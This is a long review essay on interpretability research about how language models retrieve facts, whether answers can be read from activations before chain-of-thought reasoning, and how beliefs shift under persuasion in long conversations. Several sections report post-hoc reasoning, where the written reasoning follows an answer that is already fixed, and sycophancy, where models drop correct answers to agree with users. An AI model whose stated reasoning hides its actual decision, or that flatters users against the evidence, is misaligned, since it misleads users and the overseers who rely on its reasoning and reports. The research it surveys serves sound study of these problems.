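The older account suggests that particular early layers retrieve a fact and add it to the activations at the name's position. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve a fact, using 2,000 prompts for each of two newer models.

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the activations at the name after a given layer and passed the frozen copy to all later layers. If the model still answered "German", it needed no further computation at the name. To find which earlier layers it could also do without, they replaced the activations at "Angela Merkel" in some layers with those for "Bill Gates". If the answer stayed "German" instead of changing to "English", those layers were unnecessary. They continued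 until they had a route, meaning a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer and from which none could be removed. A second search allowed the route to end later in the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
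| Average layer where the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompts where the end of the main route is enough by itself | 55.5% | 44.0% |

These results support the older account's timing, since the activations at the name usually contain the needed information by the early or middle layers. They count against the idea that each fact is stored in one place, because several layers contribute to retrieving it and a different set of layers can usually retrieve it too. The last row of the table also counts against the idea that the complete fact is already present at the name, because in about half the cases later words also had to draw on intermediate stages of the retrieval.

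A fact that takes several layers of calculation to retrieve can still count as stored, provided the calculation doesn't depend on the question. Hochman and colleagues can't tell whether it does. In most of their prompts, the relation came before the name, so the model had already read "mother tongue" when it reached "Angela Merkel". They found no strong difference in prompts with the opposite order, but they had few of them. They also don't know whether the models normally use the alternative routes or these are left over from training.

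### Memorised text that a model cannot use

Nobody knows exactly how an ordinary model's training text presented a given fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

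A model that had seen one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. It answered fewer than one question in ten. More varied biographies made a very large difference:

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
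| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at several points in the biographies. With one biography per person, a probe placed before the first fact identified the employer about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Probes succeeded only when placed just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, as if someone with this birthday and this degree worked at Meta. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could identify nearly all six facts before any of them had appeared.

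The words "was born on" might have helped those probes, so the researchers also gave the models only a name. The probes' accuracy on the name alone closely matched the models' accuracy in answering questions. Both kinds of probe required small changes to the models' input embeddings, which also changed the activations the probes read.

So a model can memorise a fact about a person without attaching it to the person's name. In these experiments, varied text helped the model attach facts to names, even when that text was about other people. When training also included five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities", accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Mixing questions and answers into the training from the start also worked, with 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions the model had never seen.

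This may explain why GPT-4.1, in the rewording tests by Faghih and colleagues, missed some facts when a question was worded one way but gave them for most other wordings. If a model has seen an obscure fact in only a few forms, it may produce the fact only when the question resembles one of them. Famous facts appear online in many forms, so a model is more likely to load them as soon as it reads the subject's name.

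### Estimating how much a model knows about a name

A model's activations could also encode whether it knows much about a subject. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, with no question in the context. They trained a simple probe called KEEN on the activations at the name to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly.

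For six models, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual share of correct answers on subjects absent from the probe's training data, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. The probe can't identify which facts the model has. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

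The probe may succeed partly by detecting what kind of thing a name refers to. In a version based on word scores, "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among the words that raised the estimate, and the models' knowledge of politicians, sports teams and films was in fact better than average. The experiment also doesn't show that the model itself makes this estimate, since the researchers may be combining information that the model doesn't combine.

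A follow-up gives better evidence that the probe tracks the information in the activations at the subject's name. Training Llama 2 on paragraphs about one subject made it worse at questions about others, but the probe's estimates for those others hardly changed. For 85 subjects on which accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%, copying the activations at the name from a middle layer to the next-to-last layer returned accuracy almost to its original level, so the model still loaded the facts but its later layers had stopped using them.

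Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of familiarity that models use. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. At the last token of a name, one feature was active almost only for known subjects and another almost only for unknown ones. The second feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men".

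The researchers then steered the model by strengthening each feature. Strengthening the unknown feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it respond that it didn't know a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known feature made it produce a made-up answer about Wilson Brown. The features also changed how much later layers attended to the name, which may be how they affect recall. The interventions were strong, about twice the normal size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in two larger models. But a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers also steered with randomly chosen features for comparison.

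In these experiments, familiarity is the closest thing to a judgment in the model's activations at the subject's name. It concerns whether the model can recall facts about the subject, not how confident it is in a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for uncertainty about the answer separately, after the question.

### Whether verdicts are there too

These studies found attributes and familiarity in the activations for a name given without a question, but no comparisons, probability estimates or opinions.

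For comparisons, the best evidence is for the values being compared rather than the result. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple formula could predict people's birth years from Llama 2 13B's activations for their names, accounting for 91% of the variation. Even here, the prompts asked for the birth year. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) predicted the result itself, such as whether one person was born before another, almost perfectly, but it used activations from the end of the full question, after both names, when the model could have made the comparison while reading the question.

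Loading every comparison in advance would also be impractical. A model needs only 1,000 numbers to know the lengths of 1,000 rivers, but it would need 499,500 verdicts to cover every pair. It could still store verdicts about a few famous pairs, or use a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests what models use when they compare, for example, the areas of two countries. The possibilities include the areas themselves, related quantities such as population, how often each name appears in the training text, and which name comes first.

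In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, a person's employer was enough to work out the employer's city. A model was trained on five reworded biographies of each person, which repeated the full name but always gave the facts in the same order. Before any fact had appeared, a probe could identify the employer 98% of the time but the city only 59% of the time. Shuffling the sentences raised the figure for the city to nearly 100%. This suggests that a model doesn't always load what follows from a fact along with the fact itself, though it can if the training text states both in varied ways. By the same reasoning, a model seems more likely to load "the Nile is the longest river" at "Nile" than a comparison with the Danube.

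Preferences come closer to being present before the question arrives. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict how strongly they prefer a task, based on their choices between pairs of tasks. The probe read the activations at the end of a single task's description, before any request to compare it with another task. Steering along the probe's direction changed the models' choices. This suggests that a model evaluates a task as it reads the description, before anyone asks which task it prefers. But the model has the whole description to work from, so it could be constructing the evaluation at that point instead of retrieving a stored one.

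*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learned its directions from complete statements labeled left-wing or right-wing. A direction that separates such statements doesn't show whether the model's activations already contain a view of a politician when it has read only the politician's name. Hernandez and colleagues included some stereotypes among their relations, such as the gender a model associates with doctors, but such an association isn't an opinion about doctors.

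The lack of evidence may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. Attributes are convenient to study because databases supply the correct answers, and the attributes rate would count "corrupt" as just another word related to a politician. The experiments on names used small models, with at most 13 billion weights, and larger ones may load more. To look for a stored comparison, researchers could give a model two river names with no question and read its activations at the second name. They would then need to show that the model had compared the two lengths, rather than their probe.

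## What a model's activations contain between the question and the answer

Just after a model reads "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", its activations could contain the two lengths, the answer, or something in between. Researchers have trained probes on activations from this point, and from later points as the model writes out its reasoning, to find out when its answer is fixed.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

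In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. They gave questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, recorded the activations at the last word of each question, and then had the models answer at temperature 0.

Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ be the average activations over questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average over the others. The probe's direction is the difference of these means, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question with activations $h$ gets the score

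$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before correct answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), $\mu$ is (2, 1), and a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the "correct" side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same before correct and wrong answers.

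The researchers trained the probe on general trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier that saw only the text of the question, trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, and with the confidence that the model stated when asked. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. The ranges across the six models were:

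| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

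On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe by about 0.05 for five of the six models. The probe beat both alternatives for every model on birth years, by 0.06 to 0.12, and on cities, by 0.07 to 0.22. The paper's text gives larger gains for birth years than its results table supports. The probe also came first for five of the six models on sums and on medals. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics a model is good at, which helps little with a new kind of question.

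The probe barely predicted success on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may depend on separate internal signals. But the same probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the important difference may be between one-step and multi-step problems. Probes trained on word problems predicted success on other word problems reasonably well, so the activations do contain relevant information, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

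The scores behave much like confidence. Questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was off by only ten years (1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne). Because these names are so famous, the probe may be detecting the familiarity that Ferrando and colleagues found in a model's activations at a name, before any question is asked.

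The signal may also reflect how hard the question is for any model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run activations through the same layers repeatedly, reports that ignoring difficulty makes the signal look about three times as large. For one of these models, on a logic task, activations at the end of the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty, while activations from the first words of its reasoning predicted more. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that predictions of GPT-OSS's success from its activations before it wrote anything got steadily worse as the model reasoned more. That makes sense if success on a hard problem depends partly on reasoning the model has not yet written.

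### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read the answer itself from the model's activations. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a difference-of-means probe at the colon predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning. They randomised whether option A or option B meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting a letter.

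AUROC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgments in every model, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. The researchers also measured how much the models needed their reasoning. They took answers that a model had got right and replaced its reasoning either with an ellipsis or with a similar passage containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

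| | Anachronisms | Social | Sport | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before reasoning (AUROC) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 87.4% | 89.8% | 77.8% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 87.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Answers changed by an ellipsis | 2% | 0% | 52% | 20% |
| Answers changed by misleading reasoning | 70% | 18% | 54% | 38% |

Reasoning improved Gemma's accuracy most on logic, where the probe did worst. On anachronisms, reasoning hardly improved its accuracy, yet a misleading argument changed 70% of its answers. So even if Gemma had an answer before reasoning, that answer could still change.

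On the sport questions, the probe could predict Gemma's answer very well before the reasoning, but removing the reasoning changed about half of the correct answers, about as many as random guessing would change. Activations can apparently contain enough information for a probe to predict an answer that the model can't reliably give without writing something first. However, the estimate of one half comes from only 50 answers, and the ellipsis may have confused the model, which did much better when the researchers simply asked it to answer without reasoning.

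The probe decoded judgments about acceptable behaviour as easily as factual ones. However, it may have been detecting little more than the general tone of the text, since an action such as "keeping things clean" is so plainly acceptable.

*Therefore I am. I Think* examines a model's decision to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The study tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, probes on the models' activations predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four model-benchmark pairs, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped soon after the reasoning began and was close to 1 by the end. The decision the probes predicted at the start matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

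### Steering the early decision

Both groups then tried to change the decision by adding a multiple of the direction they had found to the model's activations. At the strongest settings, steering reversed the following shares of tool decisions, out of 100 in each case:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
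| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool adjusted the volume. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play songs, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

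Cox and colleagues also reversed answers more often with their probe's direction than with random directions of the same size. One steered model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing such well-chosen support takes intact reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model classed 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. More than half of the sampled reversals therefore look more like the result of damaged reasoning than of a changed belief about the answer.

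Both groups kept adding the direction while the model wrote, not only before it began reasoning. Cox and colleagues continued up to the final answer, so their steering may have worked partly by pushing the model towards a particular last word. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer as a further test.

Steering also failed in GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. A probe could predict the model's answers about anachronisms in advance with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction had hardly any more effect than steering in a random direction.

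### Decisions that models reach while reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak up or stay silent. Some conversations obviously call for a correction, so Mendi and Bent compared each probe of the model's activations with a classifier given only the text.

They fine-tuned one version of the model to give its decision without reasoning. A probe read that decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. For the original model, which reasoned first, the probe's AUROC before the reasoning was 0.664, barely better than the text classifier's 0.631. It was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

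The two versions differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The results for the original model also come from short reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal beyond what could be predicted from the text.

Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify what kind of help a conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. It chose correctly among five kinds 51% of the time before the model's reasoning and 34% at the end of it, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model seems to encode what is missing from the conversation as it reads, and to determine later whether to mention it. This would be expected if the model constructs the decision from information it already has.

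Comparing probes with a classifier given only the text would also be useful for tool calls, because a prompt often makes it obvious whether any of the tools fits the request. In its main results, *Therefore I am. I Think* compares probes at different points in the reasoning but doesn't include this comparison.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) tested nine open models on made-up arithmetic problems that no model could answer from memory, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models solved nearly all the problems when they wrote out the steps. Before the steps began, probes identified the value of A in only 18% to 26% of problems, and the value of B, which takes only one sum, in 29% to 67%. Once the steps had begun, probes identified A in 93% to 100% of problems.

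The researchers then replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's activations with those from a different problem. Replacing them at "B = 2 + 3" in the original question had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B, although a probe could read B from the question's activations about half the time. Replacing activations in the written steps often changed the final answer. Qwen apparently worked out B again instead of using the value it sometimes already had. Some other model families relied slightly on the earlier activations. The researchers also kept the text of the preceding steps fixed, so the model could read the intermediate values there when it gave its final answer.

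### Easy recall and multi-step problems

Kudo and colleagues point out that their findings are compatible with Cox's. A model can answer questions about sport or anachronisms largely from general knowledge. The early probes also performed poorly on Cox's logic task, which is more like the arithmetic.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, probes could predict the final answer from the model's activations long before a monitor reading the written reasoning could identify it. On the difficult, multi-step science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the models seemed to be genuinely reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe predicted an answer with high confidence reduced the generated text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar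 accuracy.

A simpler method needs no probe. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They used four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B at two levels of reasoning. The share of questions on which the answer never changed, from before the first sentence to the end, was:

| Task | Answer never changed |
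|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 8–31% |

Sampling can cause brief switches, but ignoring them raises the range for maths only to 13% to 38%.

Forced answers, like answers to the side questions that Luo and colleagues asked, are weak evidence that the model had already decided, because it may construct an answer only when asked. A model that picks the same tool after every sentence may be repeating an easy judgment each time. A probe avoids this problem because it reads activations that the model computes with or without the probe.

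These experiments don't cover probability estimates. But Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's estimates for the same patient came from differences in the reasoning it wrote, so those estimates are unlikely to be fully determined before the model starts writing.

### The next word or the final answer

A model that reasons in writing may name several candidates before choosing one. If it is about to write "Could it be the Danube?", its activations must contain the information it needs to produce "Danube". A probe could therefore detect "Danube" in those activations even if the model later chooses another answer.

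Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes at the same positions. One probe read the candidate the model would name next, and the other read its final answer. They used synthetic puzzles with several possible answers and chose the position just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all the puzzles, and they analyzed only those it got right.

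The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. The researchers subtract chance from each and take the difference,

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.575.

The accuracy of the probe for the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before Qwen named the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, and it fell back to 39% two tokens afterwards. A researcher who tested only the token just before the answer could easily mistake preparing to write a word for making a decision. The jump to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning in Why2Speak may have the same explanation, because the model was about to write its decision.

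The low figure for the final answer doesn't rule out that Qwen's activations contained an answer. When the researchers added an artificial answer signal to the activations at a tenth of full strength, the probe detected it with 31.7% accuracy. The probe would therefore have detected a moderately strong signal of that kind, but it could have missed a weaker one or one in a different form.

The same paper contains a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe for its final answer beat guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while a probe for the next option it would mention beat that baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above the baseline before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of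 the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

The model, the positions and the type of probe differed as well as the task, so the contrast may not be due to exam questions relying more on recall than puzzles do. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately but couldn't, because some of their probes failed to train.

### Readable, used and stored

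A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so researchers have to change the activations to find out whether that information affects the answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe to detect, at the end of a model's written reasoning, whether the answer is wrong. The paper's subtitle describes this signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

Han and colleagues ran an exploratory experiment of this kind on the puzzles. They replaced the activations just before Qwen named one candidate with those from just before it named another. Qwen then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. The researchers also tried to steer the final answer directly and failed in all 400 attempts. They draw no conclusion from these failures, because their method failed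 even where the model writes its answer.

Finding a verdict early doesn't show that it was stored, since the model could have compared the Nile and the Danube while reading the question. Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has a dedicated record of whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. They suggest that their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", which become active as the model reads the sentence.

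A model is even less likely to have stored its decision about a tool call. As with Smolin and Wilder's patients, the request and the list of tools are normally new to the model when they appear in the prompt. It can apparently still construct a decision before it writes any reasoning.

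## How beliefs shift over a long conversation

A model might say at the start of a conversation that the Nile is longer than the Danube, and say the opposite fifty messages later. Only the context has changed, not the weights, so the model should give its original answer if asked again in a new chat, apart from variation due to sampling.

### Asking before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In two of the tasks, a second model tried to change the first one's mind over ten rounds of discussion. The topics were moral dilemmas and borderline requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the debate task, both models argued their side however they liked. In the one-sided persuasion task, one model used a set technique, such as giving facts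 or appealing to empathy.

In the other two tasks, nobody tried to persuade the model. It read up to 80,000 words of a political text, or researched the text online, and then answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The share of answers that changed sides was:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
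| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The main results don't include how often answers would change if the researchers asked twice with nothing in between. A model that picks one side with probability 0.85 each time will change sides in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26%, of cases. Random variation of this kind could account for many of these figures. It can't account for GPT-5's 72.7%, because a model that answers at random with the same probabilities both times changes sides at most half the time. Reading also had a real influence, since models tended to move towards the politics of the text.

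Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 at a time. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and 83% to 90% after reading the censored ones. It seems to have responded more to the general slant of the conservative texts than to particular arguments, such as those about gun control. Results for progressive texts were less regular.

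To measure beliefs through actions, the researchers gave models jobs where their actions implied a position. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had tools for inspecting applications and approving or denying entry. It turned away an applicant with missing documents, and a judge model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. After reading, Grok 4's actions changed in 23.3% of cases. In the discussions, the researchers asked what the model would do, and GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing in later rounds.

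The checkpoint example is weak evidence of a belief, because an official who favours open borders might still turn away someone without papers if the rules require it. Actions and statements also changed by different amounts. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated beliefs but 25.6% of its actions.

Sometimes a model comes to agree with the user without first having stated a view of its own. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations over five turns. In 44% of them, the model's last reply matched the user's side but its first didn't. The most common change was from a neutral reply to agreement. When users asked for an opinion directly, models typically began by replying that an AI has no personal opinions.

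### When a changed answer is the right one

The moral dilemmas had no obviously correct option, so a model that met a good argument for the other side may have had reason to switch. The same can be true of facts. Suppose a model gives the Nile a probability of 0.9 of being the longer river, and then a source that is right with probability $r$ names the Danube. The model's new probability for the Danube should be

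$$\frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r + 0.9\,(1-r)}.$$

If the source is right 60% of the time, the probability that its claim is correct is 0.14, and the model should keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, the probability is 0.68, and the model should switch. A test that counts every switch as instability would penalise the model for reasoning correctly. The switch is reasonable even though the Nile is longer, because the model can use only the evidence it has at the time.

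Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge updates by this standard. They took exam questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record, and they usually followed a trustworthy source over the user when the two disagreed. The user's claim had about the same effect when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer, so a wish to please the user doesn't seem to be the main cause.

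In a further test, half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus was steadier with users partly because it was less likely to change its answer for anyone. When the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

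A fair test of stability has to vary evidence and pressure separately, as *BeliefScope* (2026) does. The paper also warns that an average effect near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the evidence determines exactly what the model should believe. In one, the model sees triples of numbers, each labelled by whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists the rules that are still possible. It can fail by changing a correct list when nothing new has arrived, by not revising the list when someone corrects an earlier label, or by changing it in response to an irrelevant remark. Qwen3.5-9B failed these three tests in 47%, 60% and 84% of cases. A case counted as failed if any of several runs went wrong, so a single run would fail less often.

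A model can also appear inconsistent just because a problem is hard. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided this by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They checked whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as they extended the context. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics improved consistency. The same training also led to more logical failures, so a model's beliefs can stay consistent across a growing context even when its reasoning is faulty.

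### Defending an answer under challenge

A user who only tells the model it is wrong gives it very little evidence. If the model changes any answers in response, it should more often change those it was unsure of. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls this belief-consistency, and it applies whether a model changes its answers rarely or often.

Pal and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to keep their more confident answers when challenged. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the share rose with each step up in confidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't measure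 how much the share rose. A model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could still score 1.

The result can also depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. One method is to sample 100 answers and count how many match the original. Another is to ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it gives to "true". On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 with the first method, meaning it defended its confident answers, and −0.89 with the second, meaning it tended to abandon them.

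Telling three open models to state a percentage after each answer raised the average score by 0.19 with the sampling method but by only 0.01 with the other method. The model can read the stated percentage in its context when it is challenged, so the improvement needn't involve any hidden confidence. Li (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, found that feeding a model's confidence scores into its generation made its answers steadier without making them less accurate. This should have helped less if the model was already using that information to decide when to give way.

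*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how the probability of a model's first answer changes after each challenge. This can detect shifts too small to make the model change its answer.

A model can change its answer during a conversation even if it was highly confident at the start. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that mild interference in the context could change a model's answers to factual questions it had previously answered the same way every time. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* tested whether models would maintain basic truths in subjects such as geography and mathematics. Most models failed to do so, and some recent ones were steadier but still gave way under pressure.

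### Looking for factuality in the activations

A model may change its answer because its estimate has changed, or only because what it is willing to write has changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the activations of Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression probe to separate true answers from false ones. Because they supplied both answers, the probe could score an answer that the model would never have chosen.

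Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the true answer and $a^-$ the false one. The margin is

$$\sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the vacuum question, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2. A negative margin means the probe now tends to place false answers on the "factual" side.

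The margin turned negative after a very short conversation, in which the user announced that it was opposite day and two examples with reversed answers followed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. It almost certainly still knew the facts, since a model needs to know the right answer to be wrong so reliably. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer fit the context. They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both normal and opposite-day contexts, so that it had to identify the true answer in each.

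They used the new probe on two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy was:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
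| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The margin stayed positive for general questions but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The researchers chose which layer to read partly by how well it still sorted general facts after these conversations, which explains some of the stability on general questions. However, other layers showed the same contrast. The consciousness results depend on treating "no" as the true answer to whether the model has subjective experience, and that answer is disputed. This objection applies less to the chakra questions.

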